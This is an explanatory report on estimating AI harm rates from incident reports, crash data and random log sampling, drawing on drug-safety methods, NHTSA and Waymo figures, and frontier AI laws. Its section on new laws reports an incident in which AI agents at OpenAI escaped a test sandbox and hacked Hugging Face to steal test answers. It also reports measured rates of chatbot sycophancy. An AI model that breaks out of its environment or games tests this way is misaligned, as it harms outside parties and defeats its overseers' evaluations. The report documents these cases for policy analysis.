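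With β = 1.8 and b = 2.7, the test guarantees only that a flagged group's relative risk is at least 0.67, so the group could have fared better than average. The groups it flagged actually had a relative risk of 1.76. The approximate counting test was less reliable. At β = 1.6 with the third pattern of reporting, the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05. All of these results come from data with large, known disparities, so they do not show how often the tests would flag a group when the lender is fair but its applicants differ in their readiness to complain.

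### What the method needs

The researchers could calculate b for the mortgages because they had simulated the complaints. With real reports, b is an assumption, and the reports contain no information to check it against.

Evidence from other fields suggests that values of b near 1 are optimistic. The threefold gap in reporting between New York neighbourhoods is one example. In Germany, Dubrall and colleagues found that drug reports per patient rose 3.5-fold for women and 2.7-fold for men between 2012 and 2020, so women's reporting rate rose by about 30% relative to men's. The change in European reporting rules probably explains this better than any new danger to women. A shift of that size would exceed the allowance in b = 1.25.

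The method also needs reports about one system whose users the analyst can count by group. Dai and colleagues therefore exclude catalogues of accidents, and AIID is one. The 1,331 incidents in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* involve chatbots, image generators, recommendation systems and other products, so if 60% of the victims were girls, there would be no single population of users to compare that figure with.

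A company that runs a chatbot could meet this condition for its own product if it knew its users' ages or countries. It would first have to remove repeat complaints, because the tests assume that reports are independent.

### Comparing products without knowing how many people use them

Outsiders rarely know how many people use an AI product. Drug safety researchers have long had the same problem, because a database of side effects leaves out patients who took a drug and had none.

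*Disproportionality analysis* avoids the missing number of users by comparing the mix of complaints. Suppose 200 reports concern chatbot A, and 30 of them mention self-harm. Another 1,000 reports concern other chatbots, and 50 of those mention self-harm. The *proportional reporting ratio* is

(30/200) / (50/1,000) = 15%/5% = 3.

A related measure, the *reporting odds ratio*, divides the odds that a report about Chatbot A mentions self-harm (30 to 170) by the same odds for the other products (50 to 950), which gives 3.35. Researchers also compare the observed number of reports with an expected number. Chatbot A accounts for a sixth of all 1,200 reports, so if products and complaints were unrelated, it would have about 13 of the 80 reports that mention self-harm, but it has 30.

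The number of users cancels out of these ratios. So does a general readiness to complain, if it makes A's users more likely to report every kind of problem by the same factor. But the ratios still depend on the rate of other complaints. If the company fixed the faults behind 100 of A's 170 other reports, the share mentioning self-harm would rise to 30/100 and the proportional reporting ratio would double to 6, even though the chatbot had improved and no more users had come to harm.

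One rule flags a product-complaint combination if it has at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. The chi-square statistic measures how surprising the pattern would be if it arose by chance. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists these thresholds among the most frequently used. Chatbot A easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-square of about 25.

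Publicity alone could produce that result. Suppose A would normally have had ten reports of self-harm and 170 others, a share of 5.6% and a ratio of 1.1. Then newspapers cover a death linked to A, and users who would have kept quiet come forward, which triples the reports of self-harm to 30. The ratio rises to 3, although A is no more dangerous. The chi-square test can't rule out this explanation, because it only accounts for chance.

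### How large the distortions can be

*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from the World Health Organization's database of almost 40 million drug and vaccine reports. One concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, which a fraudulent paper, since retracted, had linked to autism. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after this vaccine. In 1999 it gained 42, about 100 times the expected number. Reports of autism after other vaccines also became disproportionate.

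*Semaglutide and Panic Attacks* (2026) examines US database reports on semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. Of every 10,000 reports on the drug, 6.7 described panic attacks in 2018–2022, compared with 42.0 in 2023–2024. The rise coincided with a European safety review and increased public attention. The odds that a report described panic attacks rose about sixfold for semaglutide and threefold for dulaglutide, a similar drug, but showed no clear change for empagliflozin, a different kind of diabetes drug. Before July 2023, semaglutide's adjusted odds ratios against dulaglutide and empagliflozin were 1.38 and 1.14, and neither was statistically significant.

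Publicity does not always have such an effect. *Existence of Notoriety Bias in FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Database* examined 31 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had issued warnings about. The reporting odds ratio rose for 14 of them and fell for 17, and the study concluded that the bias does not exist in the FDA's database. That conclusion is too strong, because an average near zero can hide a few very large effects, and the study also found that some warnings had a strong and immediate impact. An analyst therefore cannot correct every ratio for publicity by the same amount.

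Lawsuits can distort ratios even more than news coverage does. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied reports of bone death in the FDA's database in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*. The reporting odds ratio was 158 for tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug that was the target of mass litigation, and lawyers had submitted 84.5% of the cases. Among reports from health professionals, the ratio was 6.3, close to the 6.2 in Canada's database and not far below the 10.5 in Japan's. If the health professionals' figure is about right, litigation inflated the ratio 25-fold.

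Reports prepared for a lawsuit can also repeat one another. Fusaroli and colleagues found 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, where they expected 101. But 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and pain, a combination that appeared only six other times in the database. Without those reports, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected, so the apparent signal disappeared.

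New products attract extra reports too. Drug researchers call the peak in reporting during the first 18 months after approval the Weber effect, though Cutroneo and colleagues note that not all drugs show it. Novelty cancels out of the ratio if it increases every kind of complaint by the same factor, but it distorts the ratio if early users mostly report surprising failures and later users stop reporting familiar ones.

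### When one complaint masks another

A flood of reports can also hide a real problem. If chatbot A's users sent 400 extra complaints about an outage, the share of its reports that mention self-harm would fall from 30/200 to 30/600, or 5%, and the proportional reporting ratio would fall from 3 to 1. A flood of reports about a competitor can have the same effect. If a lawsuit prompted 300 extra reports of self-harm involving other chatbots, the self-harm share of reports about those chatbots would rise to 350/1,300, or 27%, and A's ratio would fall from 3 to 0.56.

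Drug safety researchers call it *masking* when reports about one product hide a signal for another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of severe muscle breakdown and now account for 43% of the reports of it in the global database. In 2003 the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 such reports when 23 were expected, so it looked safer than average. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the reports about statins, venlafaxine had 14 when 6 were expected. With the statin reports left in, the signal did not appear until 2010.

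Qi and colleagues measured the effect with 34 drugs that have no plausible link to bone death. All 34 had reporting odds ratios below 1, with a median of 0.16. A few drugs supplied so many of the database's reports of bone death that a ratio of 1 did not indicate average risk. Removing the reports on those few drugs raised the other ratios about 2.35-fold. Masking on this scale is probably unusual. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* (2026) cites earlier work which found that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events.

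Differences in who uses each product can also distort comparisons. Reports on the polio vaccine mentioned slow growth 36 times, against an expected 11, mostly because the vaccine is given to small children, whose growth doctors monitor. Among children between 28 days and two years old, Fusaroli and colleagues found 34 such reports against an expected 31. Similarly, a chatbot popular with lonely teenagers might have a high share of reports about self-harm even if its answers were as good as any other chatbot's. Comparing chatbots using only reports about teenage users would remove part of this difference.

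Narrowing the comparison can also create errors. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that can damage the heart, had 359 reports of heart failure against an expected 152, but among serious reports only, it had 261 against an expected 291. Patients on this drug are so ill that many of their reports count as serious whatever the complaint. The restriction therefore removed more of the mild complaints about other drugs, which raised heart failure's share of the remaining reports and so raised the expected count. An analyst who compared AI products using only their severe incidents could miss a real signal in the same way.

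### Why regulators investigate before they conclude

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) treats a high ratio as a reason to consider further investigation. If a drug and a side effect pass the chosen thresholds, the agency calls this a *signal of disproportionate reporting*, and experts then decide whether to read the individual reports. Low thresholds produce more false alarms, which leave less time for the real ones, while high thresholds delay or prevent the discovery of some side effects. The FDA is similarly cautious in titling a list drawn from its own database *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

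Researchers disagree somewhat about how well the size of a ratio indicates risk. The European Medicines Agency cites a study that found a correlation between these ratios and relative risks from epidemiological research. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the correlations in such studies as moderate to weak, and limited to certain kinds of side effect. Fusaroli and colleagues reject reading the ratio as a relative risk even after careful adjustment. These positions are compatible if experts use the ratio to decide which reports to read first. A weak correlation is enough for that, but not for claiming that one drug is three times as dangerous as another.

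For the same reason, Cutroneo and colleagues advise against using the ratios to rank drugs. A fair ranking would require equal overall reporting rates and no difference in what people choose to report. A ratio below 1 doesn't prove that a drug is safe either, since people may just report the problem less often. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 100 randomly chosen studies, many of which overstated what could be concluded from their ratios.

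A few detailed reports can be more informative than the ratio of observed to expected reports. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of sensitivity to light against an expected 37, so the ratio gives no reason for concern. But experts identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four cases the reaction went away when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it came back when the patient started again.

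An investigator who found a ratio of 3 for chatbot A could likewise read the 30 conversations, check whether the reports came before or after the news coverage, and look for copied text. If doctors and teachers had also sent reports, the investigator could calculate the ratio from their reports alone, as Qi and colleagues did with health professionals.

### AI medical devices and chatbots

No one seems to have applied disproportionality analysis to consumer chatbots yet. The closest existing data on AI products are reports of medical device malfunctions and injuries, which the FDA collects in a database called MAUDE. By August 2024, the FDA had authorised 950 devices that use AI or machine learning. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) questions how well a system designed for medical devices in general captures problems with these devices.

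Most AI medical devices have no reports to analyse. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 489 reports about 36 devices, or 5.2% of the devices it studied. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may be safe or little used, or nobody may have reported their failures.

Even the 36 devices have few reports to compare, about 14 each on average, of which one would typically involve an injury. By the thresholds above, a device with 14 reports would need four injury reports to raise a signal, and its proportional reporting ratio would then be about 5. An analyst would miss a device whose reports were only twice as likely as others' to involve an injury.

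The share of reports that involve harm also depends on which reports a study includes and what it counts as harm. Injuries and deaths make up 6% of the 489 reports. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a different set of 266 reports on devices with machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm.

Researchers have begun to sort the reports by type. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) matched MAUDE reports to devices and classified the reports under 27 kinds of problem, one of which covers software. But it recorded only whether each device had ever had a report of each kind, and disproportionality analysis requires the number of reports. A yes-or-no record makes popular devices look worse, because a device with a million uses is more likely than one with a thousand to have had at least one report of almost any problem.

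Public incident databases are even less suitable for comparing chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues describe databases built from news as broad but sparse on any particular topic. They found six individual cases of self-harm in AIID for 2025, so few chatbots, if any, would have the usual minimum of three reports. The companies' own complaint logs are probably much larger. A regulator could require several companies to classify their complaints the same way and publish the totals, which would be enough to calculate a proportional reporting ratio for each chatbot. If the companies also published how many people used each chatbot, the regulator could compare complaints per user, and fixing minor faults would no longer make a company look more dangerous.

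## Compulsory reporting and known exposure: self-driving cars and frontier AI laws

US law requires companies that run self-driving cars to report their crashes, and Waymo also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Analysts can use both to calculate a harm rate for one AI product from reports. The answer depends on which crashes they count and on how many crashes human drivers fail to report.

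### The Standing General Order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names, 106 of them in May 2026, and covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under certain conditions, as in a robotaxi. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road.

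A company must report a crash on a public road if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash meets one of the thresholds below. The thresholds come from NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026).

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
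| Tow-away | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Monthly report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the car hit another vehicle or object | No report |

These thresholds took effect on 16 June 2025. Before then, companies had to report almost any physical contact involving an automated driving system, and any driver-assistance crash in which a vehicle was towed away. The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reporting, such as when Cruise and its owner, General Motors, both reported the same crash.

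Counts from before and after June 2025 therefore measure different things, and the mix of reported crashes has changed too. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined 736 crashes from before the change. In 68 of them (9%), the self-driving car hit something. If the new rules had excluded 264 minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car, those 68 would have made up 14% of the remaining 472, even though nobody's driving had changed.

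The order can only compel a company to report crashes it knows about. Robotaxis record crashes with cameras and other sensors, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner complains. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) on driver-assistance crashes warns that a manufacturer with remote data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Tesla, Honda and Subaru had reported the most crashes at that time.

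Companies often knew little about the crashes they reported. Injury severity was available for only 98 of the first 392 driver-assistance crashes, and 11 of those 98 involved a serious injury or death. That is 11% of the crashes with known severity, but it would be only 3% of all 392 if none of the other crashes were that severe.

NHTSA does not collect mileage. Its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a company may have more crashes simply because it operates more vehicles over many more miles. When NHTSA released the first data in 2022, it said they could not be used to compare the safety of manufacturers.

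### From crash reports to a crash rate

Because Waymo publishes its mileage, Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate for its driverless cars. They started with 1,692 reports by all self-driving companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two with no usable description, which left the 736 crashes.

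Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 372 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. On these figures, Waymo's cars crashed almost twice as often per mile as human drivers.

But people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper, while Waymo had to report one to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues therefore read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the company's name on the car and the cost of its sensors. For the 372 Waymo crashes, they answered "yes" for 25 and "maybe" for 39. Counting both gives 64 crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Counting only the 25 clear cases would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

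The difference varied between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two police-reportable crashes there. The mix of cities has little effect on the overall result. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the average from 4.06 to about 3.8, and Waymo's rate is still 67% lower.

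Waymo's own researchers avoid judging which crashes people would report by focusing on those with injuries or airbag deployments, which are easier to identify in both the Waymo and human data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

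Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over this distance, while Waymo had 15. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 compared with 169 at the benchmark rate.

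Such comparisons have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits a human-driven car after 100 miles has the same record as each of those drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. According to Waymo, the United States as a whole had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022.

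These results may not hold for other companies. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), used mileage that companies reported to a California regulator and found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Most operators publish little or no mileage. A company with a poor crash rate has less reason to publish its mileage, so the published rates could be lower than the industry's average.

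### Human drivers under-report too

Waymo cites a NHTSA estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If the police record 2 property-damage crashes per million miles for human drivers, and this is 40% of the total, the true rate is 2/0.4 = 5 per million miles. If a company's robotaxis crash 4 times per million miles and it reports every crash, they would seem to crash twice as often as human drivers but would actually crash 20% less often.

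The corrected rate is sensitive to the estimated share of crashes that go unreported. Elsewhere on the same page, Waymo estimates that 69.7% of property-damage crashes go unreported, which would raise the corrected rate in this example from 5 to 6.6.

Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the benchmark with or without the correction for under-reporting. The benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles includes a correction for the 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of under-reporting may not fit the cities where it operates. It makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

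The choice of human benchmark has a larger effect in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles in the urban area, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Correcting for under-reporting explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from Waymo's adjustment for where its cars drive, since busy parts of a city have more crashes. The two studies also cover different years and areas. Waymo's injury crash rate was 76% below the human rate in the IIHS data and is 90% below the human rate in Waymo's own data.

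The human benchmarks also include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Including them is appropriate when measuring what happens as robotaxis replace ordinary traffic, but Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can crash less often than the average human and still not be safe.

### Can researchers rely on operators' reports?

Researchers judge Waymo and its competitors using reports that the companies write themselves. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read were partly redacted, and a few were redacted completely. Phrases such as "minor damage" could mean anything from a scratched bumper to a broken rear window.

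*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured what the descriptions leave out by comparing them with the boxes that companies fill in on the same form. A language model read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. It answered no for 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag had deployed, each time because the description did not mention the airbag. The recorded points of contact also showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but because of the wording, the model concluded this from the description in only seven.

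Omissions like these could have made the IIHS estimate for Waymo too low. Waymo would have matched the human rate with about 203 police-reportable crashes in its 50 million miles, instead of the estimated 64. For the true count to be that high, Teoh and colleagues would have had to misjudge 139 (45%) of the 308 crashes they rejected.

Their check suggests a smaller error. Across all companies, the reports mentioned police involvement in 16% of the crashes they had rejected, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the clear ones. They conclude that their estimate of reportable crashes is probably too high, because many of the crashes they counted did not involve the police. But they rejected far more crashes than they counted. Applied to Waymo's 372 crashes, the three percentages imply police involvement in about 83, more than their estimate of 64. The crash rate would be about 1.65 per million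 miles, or 59% below the human rate. Even this may overstate the error if police are more likely to attend a minor crash when it involves a robotaxi.

Some people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted the reports independently verified. NHTSA declined, arguing that verification would delay the reports and add to companies' work. It already checks for unreported crashes using police reports, news stories and consumer complaints, and can investigate further. Waymo says its data are highly unlikely to omit any crash with an injury or an airbag deployment, because its cars' sensors detect collisions and the law requires it to report them. It also publishes the identification number of each report it uses so others can repeat the analysis.

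Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on the operator's reports, because the other driver can file a claim whatever Waymo reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than for human drivers of recent car models. These are liability claims, so they mostly leave out crashes that were clearly someone else's fault. The insurer Swiss Re carried out the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

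### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang mainly wanted to compare self-driving cars with human drivers without using mileage, which let him include every company that reports to NHTSA. He compared the types of crash each group has, using 828 self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-reported crashes.

Like Teoh and colleagues, he first had to remove crashes too minor for most people to report. He tried two filters, and accepted a difference between the groups only if it appeared with both. For the first, he used the language model to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. The second kept any crash with at least a minor visible injury, an airbag deployment or a tow.

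Towing was a poor sign of severity because companies often recover a self-driving car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In Jang's full set of 2,450 crashes, trucks towed only the self-driving car in 791 and towed the other vehicle in 159. When Jang counted every tow as a sign of severity, severe reversing crashes seemed about ten times as common among self-driving cars as among human drivers, but none remained when he ignored tows of the self-driving car.

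Two differences held in all of his tests. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of self-driving crashes than of human ones (0.19 to 0.56 times as large), as did crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path (0.23 to 0.46 times). These ratios compare shares of crashes, so they do not show how often each type happens per mile.

To get closer to a rate, Jang used *quasi-induced exposure*, which uses the number of times other vehicles hit a type of car in place of its mileage. Suppose robotaxis make up 1% of traffic and 10,000 rear-end crashes occur. If drivers are equally likely to hit any vehicle in front of them, robotaxis will be hit in about 100 of those crashes. If robotaxis were as likely as other cars to hit the vehicle ahead, they would also be the striking vehicle in about 100. If they are the striking vehicle in only 12, their *striking ratio* is 12/100 = 0.12,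 so they cause this kind of crash at 12% of the average rate per mile.

Jang estimated a striking ratio of 0.121 for self-driving cars in the more severe rear-end crashes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.23. The ratio for human drivers is 1, because every rear-end crash has one vehicle that hits and one that is hit. Excluding the company that dominates the data, the ratio for self-driving cars was 0.143, but the interval widened to between 0 and 0.45.

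The method fails if how a car drives affects how often others hit it. If robotaxis braked so abruptly that other drivers hit them twice as often, the example would have 200 such crashes instead of 100, and the striking ratio would fall from 0.12 to 0.06. Abrupt braking would have to increase these crashes about eightfold to account for all of Jang's result. He checked how often the cars were stationary when hit and found no sign of this problem.

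The IIHS data allow a direct test of quasi-induced exposure for Waymo, whose mileage is known. In police-reportable crashes between two vehicles, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead twice and were hit from behind 13 times, a striking-to-struck ratio of 0.15. Per mile, they ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate. Quasi-induced exposure makes Waymo look slightly worse than it is, because other drivers hit its cars from behind 40% less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. With only 15 crashes, though, the gap could be due to chance.

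Jang also found that empty cars distort comparisons of severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the more severe crashes involving driverless cars, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. But about half of the driverless cars were empty. When they were occupied, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

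Quasi-induced exposure seems hard to apply to chatbots. The method requires events in which a product is involved only because it happened to be there, such as when another driver hits a self-driving car, and harmful conversations have no obvious equivalent.

### What the new AI laws require

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds:

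- a death or injury resulting from theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or from unauthorised access or changes to them
- a death or injury because a developer lost control of a model
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

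The law also covers some cases of dangerous deception by a model outside tests. Most of the harms in AI incident databases, such as biased credit scores and deepfake scams, fall below these thresholds.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers less extreme harms, but only for systems the act classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. It sets a general deadline of 15 days for reporting "serious incidents", which include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

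None of these laws requires companies to publish how much people use their products, so the reports alone cannot give a harm rate. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, individual reports in California are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary.

An incident in the summer of 2026 showed how high California's reporting threshold is. During an internal cybersecurity test, AI agents at OpenAI exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators who had limited access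 from the company.

Hugging Face noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED. A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't help if the company doesn't notice it. At the same hearing, the chair of the Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What a reporting threshold does to the data

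When reporting is voluntary, harms of any size may enter a database, with unknown probabilities. If a law sets a reporting threshold and every company complies, the reporting probability is 1 for harms above the threshold and 0 for those below it, which statisticians call *truncation*.

In the earlier example of 1,000 harms, 900 have severity 1, 90 have severity 10 and 10 have severity 100. A compulsory system would collect the following reports.

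| Reporting rule | Reports | Average severity of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, as in the earlier example | 28 | 39 |
| Compulsory from severity 10 | 100 | 19 |
| Compulsory from severity 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Every harm | 1,000 | 2.8 |

With the highest threshold, the average is even further from the true 2.8 than under voluntary reporting. But the reports now include every one of the most severe harms, so dividing their number by exposure gives the rate of such harms, which an analyst could not get from the 28 voluntary reports. The analyst can compare this rate between years as long as the threshold and companies' compliance stay the same.

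The reports contain no information about harms below the threshold. In this example, 100 harms have a severity of at least 10, and a tenth of those have a severity of 100. An analyst who assumed that the same pattern continues below the threshold would estimate that ten times as many harms, or 1,000, have a severity of at least 1. This estimate happens to be right, but the reports would be identical if 50,000 mild harms had occurred instead of 900.

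A very high reporting threshold may produce no reports for years. If a state receives none in a year, and every company complies, the 95% upper limit on the expected number of reportable incidents is about three a year. Having no reports could also mean that companies are failing to notice or report incidents.

Real thresholds are also less sharp than those assumed in the table. Under NHTSA's order, a company has to estimate whether damage exceeds $1,000, and it may prefer a low estimate. Under SB 53, someone has to decide whether a loss of control caused an injury. So attribution to AI can fail even when reporting is compulsory.

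### Proposals for better data

In April 2026, IIHS urged NHTSA to require every company to report its monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026). It also proposed a single record for each crash, limits on what companies may black out, and standard codes for damage, such as a scratched bumper or a dented panel. Teoh and colleagues had found that reading every crash description was becoming unsustainable as the number of crashes grew.

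NHTSA kept the order unchanged. It said the order was an early-warning system for finding defects, and that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies. It can still demand mileage from a company during an investigation. This approach makes sense for finding defects, but outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that choose to publish their mileage. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could add a mileage requirement then.

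For frontier AI, the proposals have focused more on finding and explaining serious incidents than on measuring rates. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Auditors could find incidents that a company had missed or kept quiet. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face attack. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep records such as agents' activity logs and make them available to investigators, which would help establish what went wrong.

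Neither proposal would provide exposure figures. A law could do so by following the two reporting levels of NHTSA's order and adding the usage figures that NHTSA does not collect. AI companies would report deaths and serious injuries individually within days, and each month they would publish the number of conversations and the number of less serious complaints of each type. If a company received 900 complaints that its chatbot had encouraged self-harm, out of 300 million conversations, anyone could calculate a rate of 3 complaints per million conversations, though this would still measure complaints rather than harm.

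## Measuring harm by random sampling

A company can avoid reporting bias by having reviewers check conversations drawn at random from its logs, because the company then sets each conversation's chance of being selected. A conversation containing a private or trivial harm is as likely to be reviewed as one containing a harm that would make the news.

User feedback offers no such protection, partly because people often like the conversations that put them at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Among conversations that users rated, these got a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of rated conversations also grew during 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude's behaviour had changed or different people had begun to leave ratings.

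### The cost of measuring rare harms

Random sampling requires reviewing many conversations when harm is rare. If reviewers read 3,000 random conversations and find no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, there could still be as many as 100,000 harmful ones daily.

Estimating a rate to within about 20% takes around 100 harmful conversations. To find that many, reviewers have to read about 100,000 conversations if one in 1,000 is harmful, and 10 million if one in 100,000 is. Companies therefore use language models to do most of the reading. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. In a sample of that size, a type of misbehaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

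### What companies have published

The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reported that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues used this figure in their trend estimate. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million, so 0.15% would be at least 1.35 million people a week.

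To get the figure, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had clinicians review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. OpenAI accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. The announcement does not give the number of conversations searched or the system's error rates, and OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as the methods improve.

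The 0.15% figure describes the state of users, not what ChatGPT did to them. OpenAI also reported that unsatisfactory answers about suicide and self-harm had fallen by an estimated 65% in real traffic, but it did not give the starting rate. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The absolute scores OpenAI published come from the "challenging" conversations discussed earlier.

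Anthropic has published more about its samples. Sharma and colleagues drew 1,499,397 random conversations from Claude's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the remaining 110,233 on several scales from "none" to "severe". On the scale for reality distortion potential, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or supplied made-up information. The first step also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so the study does not measure harm to other people, such as the victims of a scam.

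Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. About 6% of these asked for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic (it agreed with or praised the user too readily) in 9% of those. The sycophancy rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality.

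| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 conversations |
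| Sharma and colleagues | Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% of conversations |
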